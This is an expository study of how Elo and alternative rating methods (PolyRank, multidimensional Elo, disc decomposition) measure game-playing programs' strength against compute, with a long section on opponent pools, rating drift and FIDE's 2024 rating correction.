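They had no player that was perfect throughout a game of Pentago, so they built a near-perfect one by letting their best trained program search ten times as much and making it follow a 4-terabyte database of perfect play for roughly the first 18 moves. Ratings flattened as the largest networks approached its level. This is consistent with a ceiling, but the evidence is weaker than in Connect Four because this opponent can still make mistakes late in the game and was built from one of the programs it was supposed to test.

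Without a break near the solver, the ratings would have been suspect, because a line that kept climbing past perfect play could only be an artifact.

### Rating the same programs without the Elo formula

If real results followed some curve other than the logistic, an Elo fit would stretch some gaps and squeeze others, and might make a curved relationship look straight. Neumann and Gros tested this possibility in their first study of Connect Four, Oware and Pentago by rating their programs with both Elo and PolyRank, a method that estimates the comparison function from the results while it rates the players.

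They trained four copies of each network, and the networks differed only in the width of their hidden layers. Each program looked at 300 new positions per move, and every program played every other. In all three games, the average Elo rating rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of parameters. For PolyRank, they let the comparison function follow a polynomial of degree 9, which can take many shapes.

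The ratings still rose roughly in a straight line in all three games, though the rise slowed slightly among the larger networks, most visibly in Connect Four.

The PolyRank result is the best available answer to the simplest form of the charge that the straight line is an artifact of the Elo scale. PolyRank fits its curve to the data instead of assuming a logistic one, and it doesn't compute ratings by taking the logarithm of a strength. If either the logistic curve or the logarithm had been keeping the line straight, the line should have bent under PolyRank, but it bent only a little, at one end.

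Like Elo, PolyRank assumes that rating gaps add up, so its straight lines also mean that results depend only on the ratio of the two network sizes. In play, over the range tested, a network twice as large as its opponent had nearly the same advantage whether both were small or both large.

The PolyRank lines don't show that skill should be measured on an additive scale, because playing strength predicts the same results without forming a straight line. PolyRank also has to put all the players in a single order, so it can't detect players who beat each other in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, any better than Elo can.

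The flattening is harder to interpret. A comparison function of the wrong shape should distort both ends of the line about equally, because every lopsided match pairs a very weak program with a very strong one. Neumann and Gros mention flattening only among the larger networks, which suggests that extra size really does start to help less. This is plausible in Connect Four, where perfect play is within reach. But four copies per size is a small sample, and a polynomial with that many free coefficients can fit noise. Neumann and Gros don't quantify the flattening, so we can't tell whether it would become serious after another tenfold increase.

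The test is also narrow. It covered three games small enough to study on modest hardware and compared Elo with only one alternative. It varied only network size, while the compute frontiers in Hex, Connect Four and Pentago all rest on ordinary Elo fits. Its result is consistent with the other checks. The line also stayed straight when Neumann and Gros replaced the trained opponents with weakened copies of a solver, and the ratio rule appeared in raw win rates in the knapsack game. But nobody ran all of these checks on the same game with compute on the axis, which is the case people usually care about.

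One attempt to find the pattern without ratings failed. Neumann and Gros generated Connect Four positions by playing random moves, labeled them with a perfect solver, and measured how far each network's judgments were from the solver's. Errors in predicting the winner hardly changed with network size, and rose again for the largest networks. Errors in choosing moves shrank a little, but neither kind of error followed a power law.

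The use of random positions may explain this, since strong programs rarely reach them. When Neumann and Gros later used positions from the programs' own training games, larger networks' evaluations were clearly closer to the solver's. So improvement with size is visible without ratings, although the power law is not.

### Curves that bend, reverse or miss

Neumann and Gros first attributed the falling ratings of the largest Oware networks to a training problem, since a large network can in principle do anything a small one can. They later saw the same reversal in Checkers. The ceiling set by perfect play does not explain the drop in Oware, because Oware programs trained with different settings reached higher ratings.

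Neumann and Gros trace the reversal to the way these games end. Players of Oware and Checkers remove pieces from the board, so many different games finish in the same few nearly empty positions, which therefore come up often in training. The largest Oware networks got better at evaluating these positions but worse at evaluating openings. The improvement didn't make up for the loss, because few options remain near the end of a game and even a simple search can usually find the right move. During training, the largest network first learned the early positions and then partly forgot them. The explanation fits Oware better than Checkers, where the shift toward late positions is more gradual and harder to measure.

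In the newest results, Zheng and colleagues tested how well their lines for the video games Starpilot and Craftax hold beyond the data. The slopes of these lines correspond to exponents of 0.60 and 0.56. They fitted the lines to agents trained with up to 10^17 arithmetic operations, then trained agents with 100 times as many. In both games, the new agents' ratings were about 80 points below the line, which is the difference between a 50 percent score and a 61 percent score.

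That is quite accurate for a forecast over two tenfold steps, but the last step looks less accurate on its own. Between agents whose network sizes both came from the forecast, the final tenfold increase in compute added about 210 points in Starpilot and 123 in Craftax, compared with 241 and 224 on the fitted lines. They tried only one network size per game at the largest budget, so a better choice might have reduced the shortfall. Still, both shortfalls are consistent with diminishing returns.

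The rating curve bends much more clearly with thinking time. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a small AlphaZero-style chess program, rated by games against versions of the chess engine Stockfish 13. The program's rating rises from 1,658 with no search to 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. If no search counts as one look at the position, the average gain is about 319 points over five tenfold steps, but the last step added only 137. The network stays the same throughout, so this curve is weak evidence about training compute.

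The ratio rule failed in matches between programs trained by different methods. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026) trained programs for Connect Four and 7×7 Hex to learn the value of a position by looking only one move ahead during training. They played these programs against AlphaZero programs that ran 512 search simulations per move. The simpler programs needed at most 7 network evaluations per move in Connect Four and 49 in Hex, and their training also took much less compute.

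The simpler programs scored a little over 45 percent in Connect Four and 69 percent in Hex. If Jones's exponent applied to any two Hex programs, the simpler ones should have lost clearly in Hex, because they used less compute. They won by a margin worth about 140 Elo points, so an exponent measured among AlphaZero programs can't be used to predict a match against a program that learned some other way.

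## How well one number per player predicts real results

Predicting results from one number per player takes three assumptions, each stronger than the one before. Transitivity puts the players in order. Additivity places them on a scale where rating gaps add up and the same gap means the same expected score at every level. The logistic comparison function requires that the quantities being added are log-odds.

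A straight line against log compute needs additivity but not the logistic curve, so it matters which assumption fails in real games.

### Players who beat each other in a cycle

Elo gives all three strategies in rock-paper-scissors the same rating. It therefore predicts a 50 percent chance of winning in matches that always end the same way, as Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) point out in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*. They also show that Elo works exactly when, for any three players A, B and C, the log-odds of A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A add up to zero.

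Serious games break this condition too. Balduzzi and colleagues looked at results for seven versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo and a rival Go program called Zen. One version of AlphaGo relied on a value network, which estimates who is winning, and another on a policy network, which suggests moves. The last column shows predictions from a richer rating the researchers proposed.

| Match | Actual score | Elo prediction | Multidimensional Elo |
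|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo picks the wrong favorite in two of the three matches.

*CHSM8* (2026), which presents neural networks that play chess in a style described in words, reports a similar problem. One of these networks was rated 1890 in games against a weakened version of the engine Stockfish, and a rival, Otter, was rated 2021. By the Elo formula, the new network should have scored 32 percent in a match against Otter, but it scored 56 percent. The weakened Stockfish mixes deliberate mistakes with strong moves, so these ratings partly measure how well a program plays against that odd style.

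Both cycles involve programs that choose their moves in different ways. Cycles are probably less likely among programs that share a training method and differ only in compute, though only the results of their games can confirm this.

### An order without a scale

Additivity can fail even when there are no cycles. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, describe three players with a clear order. Player 1 scores, say, 55 percent against each of the others, and player 2 scores 95 percent against player 3. No scale fits these results. Player 1 does equally well against players 2 and 3, so under any rising curve those two must have the same rating, which predicts that they split their games.

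If all three pairs play equally often, the best-fitting Elo ratings make these predictions:

| Match | Actual score | Elo prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 against player 2 | 55% | 39% |
| Player 1 against player 3 | 55% | 71% |
| Player 2 against player 3 | 95% | 79% |

Player 2 is rated 77 points above player 1, despite losing most of the games between them. When every pair plays the same number of games, Elo ranks players by their average score, and player 2 ranks higher because it often beats player 3. If player 2 always beat player 3, player 1 could win almost two-thirds of its games against each opponent and still rank second.

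The gap measured in direct play can also be larger than the sum of the shorter gaps. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A scores 55 percent against B, B scores 52 percent against C, and A scores 90 percent against C. Adding the gaps through B puts A 49 Elo points ahead of C, but the direct match puts A 382 points ahead. Jones found the same pattern in Hex, though it was far weaker.

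The ratings then depend on the schedule. If A and C never meet, their fitted gap is 49 points no matter how many games the other pairs play. In *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) prove more generally that whenever log-odds don't add, at least two schedules lead the same players to different final ratings. Each schedule still has only one set of final ratings, so the ratings can settle even when log-odds don't add.

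### Ratings with more than one number

Researchers have tried to fix these failures by giving each player more numbers. Multidimensional Elo, the richer rating in the Go table, keeps the ordinary rating r and adds a pair of coordinates, x and y. In units of natural logarithms,

log-odds of A against B = (rA − rB) + (xA·yB − yA·xB)

The last term changes sign when A and B swap places, as log-odds must, but its value for A against C doesn't have to equal the sum of its values for A against B and B against C. Rock, paper and scissors get equal ratings and coordinates at the corners of a triangle, and the last term produces the cycle. The method's success with the Go programs is less impressive than it looks, because it uses 24 numbers to describe only 28 pairings among eight programs.

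Bertrand and colleagues proposed a method called disc decomposition, which drops the ordinary rating and uses only pairs of coordinates. When the players have a clear order, each pair converts into a strength u and a consistency v:

log-odds of A against B = vA·vB·(uA − uB)

A consistent player beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones more reliably than an inconsistent player, whose results are closer to coin tosses. In the three-player example, this rating puts the players in the right order.

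Bertrand and colleagues hid a fifth of the pairings in many tables of results and predicted them from the rest. In an artificial game that was half Elo and half cycle, Elo's typical error was 19 percentage points. Disc decomposition with two pairs of numbers per player reduced this to 5. Averaged over a large collection of games, it also predicted better than multidimensional Elo while using fewer numbers. In Connect Four, however, using more numbers per player didn't improve the predictions, and the researchers couldn't explain why. This is mildly reassuring for the straight lines against log compute in Connect Four, since it gives no sign of a pattern that one number misses.

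They also applied the method to strong players on the chess site Lichess and to StarCraft tournaments. The chess results were fully transitive when they kept only pairs who had played each other more than 80 times. StarCraft looked less transitive, even among pairs with more than 200 games.

A second number per player makes it less clear what a straight line means. If programs became more consistent as their compute grew, the odds between neighbors could stay constant while the gains in strength (u) shrank. The Elo line would then be straight, but the line for u would flatten.

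### Logistic or normal

Even if gaps do add, the predicted result depends on the choice of curve. In the earlier ladder of five programs, each one scores 75 percent against the one below, and the logistic curve gives the bottom program 1 win in 82 games against the top one. On the normal curve, a 75 percent score corresponds to a gap of 0.674 standard deviations. Four such gaps make 2.70, which gives the bottom program a 0.35 percent chance, or 1 win in 287 games.

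| Steps apart | Underdog wins, logistic curve | Underdog wins, normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 4 |
| 2 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 11 |
| 3 | 1 in 28 | 1 in 46 |
| 4 | 1 in 82 | 1 in 287 |

Matches between programs of similar strength barely distinguish the logistic curve from the normal one. For programs half a step apart, the favorite scores 63.4 percent on the logistic curve and 63.2 percent on the normal one, so telling which is right would take roughly 250,000 games. Between the top and bottom of the ladder, 1,000 games would usually be enough, because the underdog would win about 12 on the logistic curve and 3 or 4 on the normal one.

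Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, developed a test that works for any chosen curve. It measures the misfit, which is the distance between the observed table of win rates and the closest table the curve could produce. If everyone plays everyone, the smallest misfit the test can detect is proportional to 1/√(nk), where n is the number of players and k is the number of games per pair, so quadrupling the number of games per pair halves it. But the test only covers pairs that have played. If the largest and smallest programs never meet, the other games can't show whether the curve would have predicted their match.

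The effect of a wrong curve on a line of ratings against log compute depends on which programs play each other. If only neighbors on the ladder play, every curve gives equal gaps and the line stays straight. But suppose every program plays only the bottom one, and the normal curve is the true one. The logistic formula would then put the four higher programs at 191, 405, 663 and 982 points instead of the evenly spaced 191, 382, 573 and 763. The line would bend upward, as if each increase in compute helped more than the last. If the true curve were flatter than the logistic at the extremes, the line would bend down and look like diminishing returns.

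### The curve for chess programs

Oliveira, Ailon and Davidov (2018), in *A New and Flexible Approach to the Analysis of Paired Comparison Data*, estimated the curve for chess programs instead of assuming one. Neumann and Gros later used this method, PolyRank, to re-rate AlphaZero programs.

PolyRank starts with a table of win rates. The inverse of the comparison function turns each win rate into a rating gap. PolyRank writes this inverse as a polynomial that must always rise and give a gap of zero at 50 percent. It then fits the coefficients and the ratings together, minimizing the sum of squared errors between the gaps calculated from the win rates and the differences between the ratings. Oliveira and colleagues set the size of a rating point by making the curve run from −1 to 1.

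A degree-7 polynomial can closely approximate the logistic curve for win rates between 1 and 99 percent, so PolyRank could have fitted a logistic curve if the data had followed one.

The data came from 186 free chess programs, each of which had played roughly 40 opponents about 32 times each. Oliveira and colleagues left out the draws. The estimated curve stopped changing much once the polynomial reached degree 7 and the data included 60 programs. It was flatter at the extremes than the logistic curve, so two equal steps led to a less lopsided score. The last two columns below show how many points the ordinary Elo formula would give for each step if it used scores from the estimated curve.

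| Score over one step | Two steps, logistic | Two steps, estimated | Elo points for first step | Elo points for second step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 60% | 59% | 35 | 28 |
| 70% | 84% | 77% | 147 | 63 |
| 90% | 99% | 92% | 382 | 42 |

In the bottom row, a line drawn from matches against one weak program would seem to flatten almost completely after the first step, though both steps are the same size on the estimated scale.

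Oliveira and colleagues concluded that the chess federation's model doesn't seem to apply to computer chess. The misfit is large, but their data are weakest at the extremes. Over 32 games, the difference between 92 and 99 percent is only about two wins, and leaving out draws makes the samples smaller. They judged the fit by comparing plotted curves, without a formal test. PolyRank also assumes additivity, so if some programs had particular trouble with certain opponents, averaging over those quirks could have flattened the curve.

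Jones's direct matches in Hex were more lopsided than the shorter gaps predict, whereas a flat curve like this one would have made them less lopsided. There may be no single curve that suits every game.

Yamasaki (2026), in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*, gave the curve even more freedom by requiring only that it never fall. The method fits ratings with a logistic curve, refits the curve to those ratings, and can then repeat both steps. For 457 tennis players in the 2025 season, it predicted unseen pairings better than the logistic model over a wide range of training set sizes. For English football and American baseball, it helped only when there was little training data. In simulations with similarly little data, Yamasaki traced the gain to the logistic model fitting noise, so that gain doesn't show whether the logistic curve is wrong.

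### A rejected model that predicts well

Tang and colleagues tested the Bradley-Terry model on eight sets of results, from 27 types of deck in the card game Hearthstone to 426,000 Go players. They split each set in half at random and fitted ratings to the first half. On the second half, they compared Bradley-Terry, using new ratings fitted to that half, with the same model plus two terms computed from the first-half ratings. If Bradley-Terry is right, the new ratings already contain everything useful, so the extra terms should help only by chance.

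The test statistic is twice the improvement in log-likelihood, a measure of how probable a model makes the results. By their cautious standard, it would exceed about 7.5 by chance one time in twenty. It was 37 for tennis, 150 for the board game Renju, 2,020 for chess and 193,411 for Go.

It is unclear what these figures show, even though they look decisive. The fresh ratings can account for any difference between the two first-half ratings, so only the sum of those two ratings adds new information. That sum can't predict which player will win, because Tang and colleagues had shuffled which player they listed first.

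Their other tests are easier to interpret. The first test failed to reject the Bradley-Terry model for Hearthstone and for Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two language models gave the better answer. When they replaced the extra terms with ones from a rating that allows cycles, they rejected the model for both datasets, with p-values of 0.001 or less. Another test used each player's Elo rating just before each game, and it rejected the model on all eight datasets with the larger of two update sizes. But this test also reacts to players who improve or decline. A trained program with fixed settings does neither, so that part of the evidence doesn't apply to lines of Elo against log compute.

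Elo still predicted the next game well. The table shows each method's average penalty, where the penalty for a game is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the method gave to the result. Lower is better, and always guessing 50 percent gives 0.693.

| Results | Games per player | Elo | Several numbers per player | Separate win rate for each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 39 | 0.571 | 0.583 | 0.675 |
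| Tennis | 53 | 0.624 | 0.637 | 0.682 |
| Scrabble | 201 | 0.673 | 0.679 | 0.689 |
| Hearthstone | 4,626 | 0.690 | 0.685 | 0.685 |
| Chatbot Arena | 23,157 | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.662 |

Tang and colleagues explain this by splitting the total penalty into two parts. The first is the penalty that the best fixed ratings, chosen with hindsight, would have had. It comes from the model being wrong, and richer models have less of it. The second, called regret, is the extra penalty from having to learn the ratings as the games come in.

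Elo's update rule is a form of gradient descent. After each game, it moves the ratings a small step in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. For a penalty of this shape, a standard theorem limits the average regret to a constant times √(N/T), where N is the number of players and T is the number of games. The limit holds whether or not the Bradley-Terry model is true. A richer model has more numbers to estimate from the same games. For 1,000 players, a model with a separate win rate for each pair has 499,500 numbers to estimate, compared with 1,000 for Elo.

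When each player has few games, regret is the larger source of error, and Elo predicts better than the richer rating. With enough games, the error from using the wrong model becomes larger. Tang and colleagues found that the richer rating beat Elo when they kept only 480 very active Go players, who averaged about 2,150 games each against one another. Jones's Hex experiment also has many games per pair, so Elo's success with sparse data is a poor reason to trust it there.

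### Ranking players and measuring gaps

One reply to these failures is that a rating only has to predict results. In simulations, Tang and colleagues found that methods that predicted better also ordered more pairs correctly. That may be enough if the aim is to pick the strongest program.

An uneven schedule can even make Elo rank players in the wrong order. Tang and colleagues constructed five players with a clear ranking, in which the second-best would beat the third-best 60 percent of the time. But these two never meet, and each plays only one or two of the others. With unlimited games, Elo puts the third-best player about 640 points above the second-best.

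Checking whether ratings rise in a straight line with log compute means comparing rating gains, such as the gain from 1 to 10 units of compute with the gain from 100 to 1,000. This requires more than ranking players correctly, because a rating point must mean the same thing at both ends of the scale.

In reply to Bertrand and colleagues, Vadori and Savani (2023) prove in *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* that Elo recovers the right order of any transitive set of players without ties if we first squeeze all the win rates strongly enough toward 50 percent. The squeeze makes a 51 percent score count almost as much as a 99 percent score, so a player's rating depends on how many opponents it beats, and the right order reveals little about the gaps between players. Vadori and Savani also show that multidimensional Elo and disc decomposition can both get the order wrong.

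If ten programs each had ten times the compute of the one before, and the program with more compute always had the better score, their ratings after the squeeze would be almost equally spaced. The line against log compute would then be almost perfectly straight. This would happen whether ten times the compute gave a 51 percent score or a 99 percent score, and even if the advantage shrank at every step, so the line would show only how the experimenter had spaced the programs.

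Additivity gives rating gaps their meaning. If one curve predicts all the results from rating differences, a 100-point gap means the same score at every level, and only the size of a point is left to choose. Without additivity, the same gap can mean different scores at the top and the bottom. *CHSM8* accordingly treats the order of its chess programs as more reliable than the margins of error around their ratings.

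Good average predictions can't establish additivity, because most of the games being predicted are between players of similar skill. In the chess data that Tang and colleagues used, most games were between players within 20 percentile points of each other in the rankings. Programs can play each other thousands of times whatever the gap in skill, so researchers can test additivity directly, as Neumann and Gros did for network size in their knapsack game.

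## The pool of opponents and the drift of ratings over time

The same program can get a different rating if it faces different opponents, plays faster games or joins a rating list that has drifted for twenty years. A line of ratings against log compute therefore depends on the games that connect the weakest programs to the strongest.

### What an anchor fixes

Only differences between ratings matter, so someone has to choose the zero point. The usual method is to hold one player, called the anchor, at a fixed rating, as Jones did with MoHex.

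When two lists have different anchors but share a player, shifting one list by a constant can make that player's ratings agree, but it may not align the other players. Suppose program P has 2800 on one list and 3000 on another, while program Q has 2600 on the first and 2700 on the second. Subtracting 200 from the second list makes P match but not Q. P leads Q by 200 points on the first list and by 300 on the second, so no single shift can make both match.

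Rating gaps differ between lists that use different playing conditions. The developers of the chess engine Stockfish explain that time limits, opening positions and the choice of opponents all affect the gaps they measure. In their example, one engine plays another and finishes with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. The winner is clearly better, but its score is 58.5 percent, a gap of only 60 points. If the games start from positions that favor one side, fewer end in draws and the gap can grow.

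A player's rating also depends on the time limit. FIDE keeps separate lists for standard, rapid and blitz chess, and the Elo formula predicts that a player with a 500-point lead will score 95 percent in all three. Sonas (2024), in *Compression and Calculation Improvements*, a statistical report for FIDE, puts the actual scores at about 85 percent in standard chess, 83 in rapid and 82 in blitz.

Comparing programs with people is harder still. Some lists gave Stockfish 15.1 more than 4,000 points, while the highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. If both ratings were on one scale, Carlsen would score about 0.16 percent against Stockfish, or one draw in roughly 310 games. Stockfish's developers call rating their program on a human scale "an almost impossible task", because someone would have to keep playing it until they had at least a handful of draws and wins. At that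 rate, five draws would take more than 1,500 games, and the resulting rating would still have a margin of error spanning about 340 points.

Neil Thompson, Shuning Ge and Gabriel Manso make the comparison anyway in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*. They subtract Carlsen's 2882 from a rating of 3547 for Stockfish 13, citing a computer rating list, and treat the 665-point difference as an ordinary rating gap. With that gap, Carlsen would draw about one game in 23. The difference between one in 23 and one in 310 comes partly from real improvement between two versions of Stockfish and perhaps partly from the rating lists, but games against people can't show how much comes from each.

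### Near-copies, thin links and priors

When log-odds don't add, fitted gaps depend on who plays whom. Lanctot and colleagues show that adding near-copies of one player can change these gaps. In their example from the previous section, A scores 55 percent against B, B scores 52 percent against C, and A scores 90 percent against C. If all three pairs play equally often, the fitted gap between A and C is about 221 points, which predicts a 78 percent score. With ten identical copies of B instead of one, the gap falls below 100 points and the predicted score falls to about 63 percent, even though no one plays differently. Each copy adds one match against A and one against C, and these matches imply a small gap, while the lopsided match between A and C still counts only once. As more copies are added, the gap approaches 49 points, the value implied by the matches against B alone.

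Experiments on compute produce many near-copies of the same program. Jones's Hex pool held about 14 snapshots of each model on average, and Neumann and Gros trained every network six times. If most of the near-copies are in the middle of the compute range, the rating gap between the weakest and strongest programs depends mainly on how each does against those mid-range programs. This can change the slope of the line of Elo against log compute, much as rating the Hex programs against a single top opponent did, but it doesn't necessarily bend the line.

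Stockfish's developers test proposed changes by playing the new version against the old one. The two versions share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so their match may give a different rating gap than games against varied opponents would.

Having few matches between groups of players causes a different problem. Hamilton and colleagues analyze the extreme case, in which only one path of matches connects any two players. The rating gap between two players is then the sum of the gaps along that path, and games outside the path can't correct an error in any of those gaps.

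Suppose ten programs form such a chain, and each scores 75 percent against the next in a match of 100 games. Each gap is 191 points, with a standard error of about 40. Chance errors partly cancel, so the full distance of about 1,720 points has a standard error of about 120, or 7 percent.

Errors with a common cause don't cancel. Suppose only one program plays both a weak group and a strong group, and it performs 50 points above its true level against the weak programs and 50 points below it against the strong ones. The measured rating gap between any weak program and any strong one will then be 100 points too large. On a graph against log compute, ratings would appear to jump suddenly between the two groups.

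Ghita, in *Why chess ratings don't mean what they used to*, reports that more than 80 percent of FIDE-rated games in 2025 were between players from the same national federation. From nearly 200,000 games between players from different federations, Ghita estimates that Vietnamese players perform 101 points above their ratings, while Swiss and Austrian players perform 64 points below theirs. By these figures, a Vietnamese player would score about 72 percent against an Austrian with the same rating. The exact figures need some caution, because players who travel to tournaments may not be typical of their countries and the article promotes Ghita's book on the subject.

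*CSE702 Week 3*, University at Buffalo lecture notes by the computer scientist Kenneth Regan, gives the example of an isolated region where everyone is underrated by 200 points. The ratings there would still predict local games correctly, so those games could never expose the error.

A prior, the starting assumption that keeps fitted ratings finite, affects the highest and lowest ratings. It can be expressed as imaginary games. Since March 2024, FIDE has added two draws against 1800-rated opponents to every newcomer's results, as Sonas had proposed. If a newcomer wins five games out of five against 1800s, the two draws make the score 6 out of 7, or odds of 6 to 1, which gives a rating of 2111.

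Programs that fit ratings, such as BayesElo, also use priors. With few games, a prior pulls the strongest players down and the weakest up, so it can make a line shallower or bend its ends. With many games, the prior has little effect. If a player scores 99 percent over 1,024 games against one opponent, a prior of two imaginary draws shrinks the 798-point gap by only about 16 points.

### How points enter and leave a list

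The meaning of a rating can also change on a list that runs for years. If all players have the same K, a game only moves points from one player to the other, so the total changes only when somebody joins or leaves.

Suppose a child joins at 1400, improves to 2000 and then gives up chess. The child leaves with 600 points that other players lost. If those players are as good as ever, their lower ratings now represent the same skill as their old ones did. This is deflation, where a given rating comes to mean more skill than before. Inflation is the opposite. It can happen when a newcomer who plays at a 1400 level starts at 1600 and loses 200 points to opponents, or when an established player declines and loses 200 points before retiring.

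Unequal K values also change the total number of points in the pool. When a junior with K = 40 beats an adult with K = 20, the junior gains twice as many points as the adult loses. This adds points to the pool and works against deflation. But Sonas warns that many juniors mostly play other juniors. Both players then have K = 40, so their games add no points even though both are improving. Chess Scotland handles this by letting both players gain points when two equally rated juniors draw.

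### The correction of March 2024

On a sound rating list, a player rated 1658 has the same odds against one rated 1398 as a player rated 2658 has against one rated 2398. The example is from Krunic (2024), *Will it become fair enough?*, an interview with Regan.

By the late 2010s, FIDE ratings had stopped predicting scores accurately. Sonas (2020), in *What's Wrong With the Elo System?*, compared predicted and actual scores in games from 2017 to 2019. In 22,150 games between players rated in the 1900s and players rated in the 1400s, the stronger side should have scored 92 percent but scored 86.6 percent. Favorites scored less than predicted at nearly every level, with the largest shortfall among players rated between 1400 and 1800 and the smallest among the top players.

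By the time of his 2024 report, favorites with a 200-point lead were scoring 68 percent instead of 76, which corresponds to a real gap of about 131 points. Sonas also took players at various ratings and calculated the rating that their results against 1400-rated opponents implied:

| Rating on the list | Rating implied by results against 1400s |
|---|---|
| 1000 | 1144 |
| 1100 | 1197 |
| 2000 | 1731 |
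| 2200 | 1865 |

Players listed at 1000 and 2000 were 1,000 points apart on the list, but their results in play corresponded to a gap of only 587 points. Sonas tried eight or ten ways of measuring this and kept getting about 60 percent of the listed gap.

FIDE's remedy was to shrink the range below 2000 to 60 percent of its width:

new rating = old rating + 0.4 × (2000 − old rating)

FIDE raised the ratings of about 350,000 players on March 1, 2024, according to *FIDE Adjusts Ratings For 350,000 Players In Major Change* (TarjeiJS, 2024). A 1000 became 1400, a 1500 became 1700, and ratings of 2000 or more stayed the same. FIDE also raised the minimum rating from 1000 to 1400.

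### A stretched list or a wrong curve

Real scores were less lopsided than the logistic curve predicts, just as Oliveira and colleagues found among chess programs. A wrong curve alone probably doesn't explain this, because it should produce roughly the same mismatch every year. Sonas could see FIDE's mismatch in games from 15 years earlier, but it had become much worse since.

Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, used 7.7 million games from January 2016 to April 2023 and had to adjust the ratings by a different amount for each month. His formula shrinks rating gaps below 2000 to 67 percent of their original size at the start of that period and to 57 percent at the end. After this adjustment, when the two players' ratings average 1700, his fitted model gives a 200-point favorite an expected score of about 76 percent and a 400-point favorite about 91 percent,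 almost exactly as the Elo formula predicts. Milvang built logistic curves into the model, so this agreement doesn't confirm the shape of the curve, but it does suggest that rescaling the ratings removes most of the mismatch.

Random error in the ratings also makes favorites score less than their ratings predict, because players with high ratings have partly been lucky. This effect is probably too small to explain FIDE's figures. If true skill has a standard deviation of 300 points and the ratings have random errors of 100, real gaps in skill average 90 percent of the listed gaps, well above 60 percent.

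Sonas attributes the deflation to the formula that sets players' first ratings. From 2010 to 2013, newcomers who started in the 1100s gained an average of 22 points in their next 15 games, while those who started above 2000 lost points. The first ratings were too spread out, but the low and high errors roughly canceled. Later, far more people started low, and the most common first ratings were between 1000 and 1199. These players took points from their opponents, who then became underrated and took points from others, until most of the list was underrated. Sonas calls this a "deflation engine". He argues that a new table of expected scores wouldn't have helped, because the ratings would have adjusted to it and ended up just as misleading.

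He also notes that the number of players at 2200 or above stayed between 20,000 and 21,000 every January from 2010, while the rest of the list grew enormously. This is weaker evidence, because most of the new players may never have become that good.

### What later checks found

Before FIDE made the correction, Sonas simulated what would have happened if it had taken effect in January 2022. The simulated correction removed about two-thirds of the mismatch in games from 2022 and 2023. He thought the rest remained mainly because the correction didn't change ratings above 2000.

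Regan checked the formula by measuring how closely players' moves matched those of a strong engine in games from 2010 to 2019. On several measures, such as the number of sizable errors, the relationship with ratings was close to a straight line after the correction. The average size of errors fit better with a smaller correction or none, but Regan still supported the full 400 points.

There is less evidence from the period since March 2024. Ghita (2024), in *FIDE rating changes*, found that players at an age when skill is usually steady had lost 3 points on average by October 2024, while those at an age when it usually improves had gained 2. Ghita (2025), in *FIDE Ratings Revisited*, tracked the rating list until June 2025 and found that the average rating was falling by about a point a month and that many players were clustered at the new minimum of 1400.

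Ghita takes the falling average as a sign that deflation continues. But about 3,500 new players were joining each month, and if they were weaker than the existing players, the average would have fallen even if every rating had been accurate. The same objection applies to Ghita's falling percentiles, including the rating needed for the top 1 percent. A better test would repeat Sonas's comparison of predicted and actual scores on games played since the correction.

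### Stable ratings at the top

Chess players have more often complained that grandmasters' ratings have inflated, by as much as 150 points. Regan's work on move quality contradicts this. He writes in his notes that high ratings were "remarkably stable since the late 1970s", at least in Europe, where most of the recorded games took place. His evidence ends between 2011 and 2015.

This is compatible with Sonas's finding that deflation began among weak newcomers and took longest to reach the best players, who mostly play one another. Sonas saw the number of players above 2600 begin to shrink only around 2023. A FIDE rating of 2700 may therefore have represented nearly the same skill in 1980 and 2010, even though the skill represented by a rating of 1500 changed over the following decade.

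Rule changes can also disturb the top of the list. FIDE has long treated rating gaps of more than 400 points as if they were about 400, which caps a favorite's expected score at 92 percent. In October 2025, it dropped this cap for players rated above 2650. Friedel (2025), in *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule*, quotes Sonas's figures for earlier games, in which players rated 2600 to 2799 scored 192 out of 199 against opponents rated below 2000. At that rate, a grandmaster would score about 12.5 out of 13 against such opponents. A player rated 2650, who still has the cap, would gain about 5 rating points from that result, while a player rated 2651 would lose about 5, because the expected score in FIDE's table is 100 percent for gaps this large.

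### Which compute curves can drift

The ratings of programs with fixed settings can't drift if researchers fit them all at once, because no points pass from one generation of players to the next. Drift therefore doesn't affect the lines for Hex, Connect Four and Pentago.

Drift can affect historical curves, which combine ratings from different years. One widely available series, Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024), gives the best computer rating for each year from 1985 to 2023. The ratings originally come from the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF), which plays chess programs against one another. Our World in Data took the ratings up to 2019 from a Chess.com video, because it could find them in no other format, and the later ones from the association's own lists.

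The association also moved its zero several times. Chess Programming Wiki's *SSDF* records these changes, most of which were meant to bring the list into line with human ratings:

| Year | Change to the list |
|---|---|
| 1985 | −49, then −23 |
| 1986 | −17 to −22 |
| 1987 | about −3 |
| 1988 | about −18 |
| 1989 | about −70 |
| 2000 | −100 |

Moving every rating by the same amount doesn't change the differences within one list, but it does affect a series that takes one number from each year's list. A program from 1999 is rated from the old zero and a program from 2001 from the new one, so the difference between them is 100 points too small. Our World in Data explains its change of source but mentions no adjustment for the changes of zero. If nobody made one, the series understates how much programs improved between 1985 and 2001 by about 210 points, the total of the changes after 1985.

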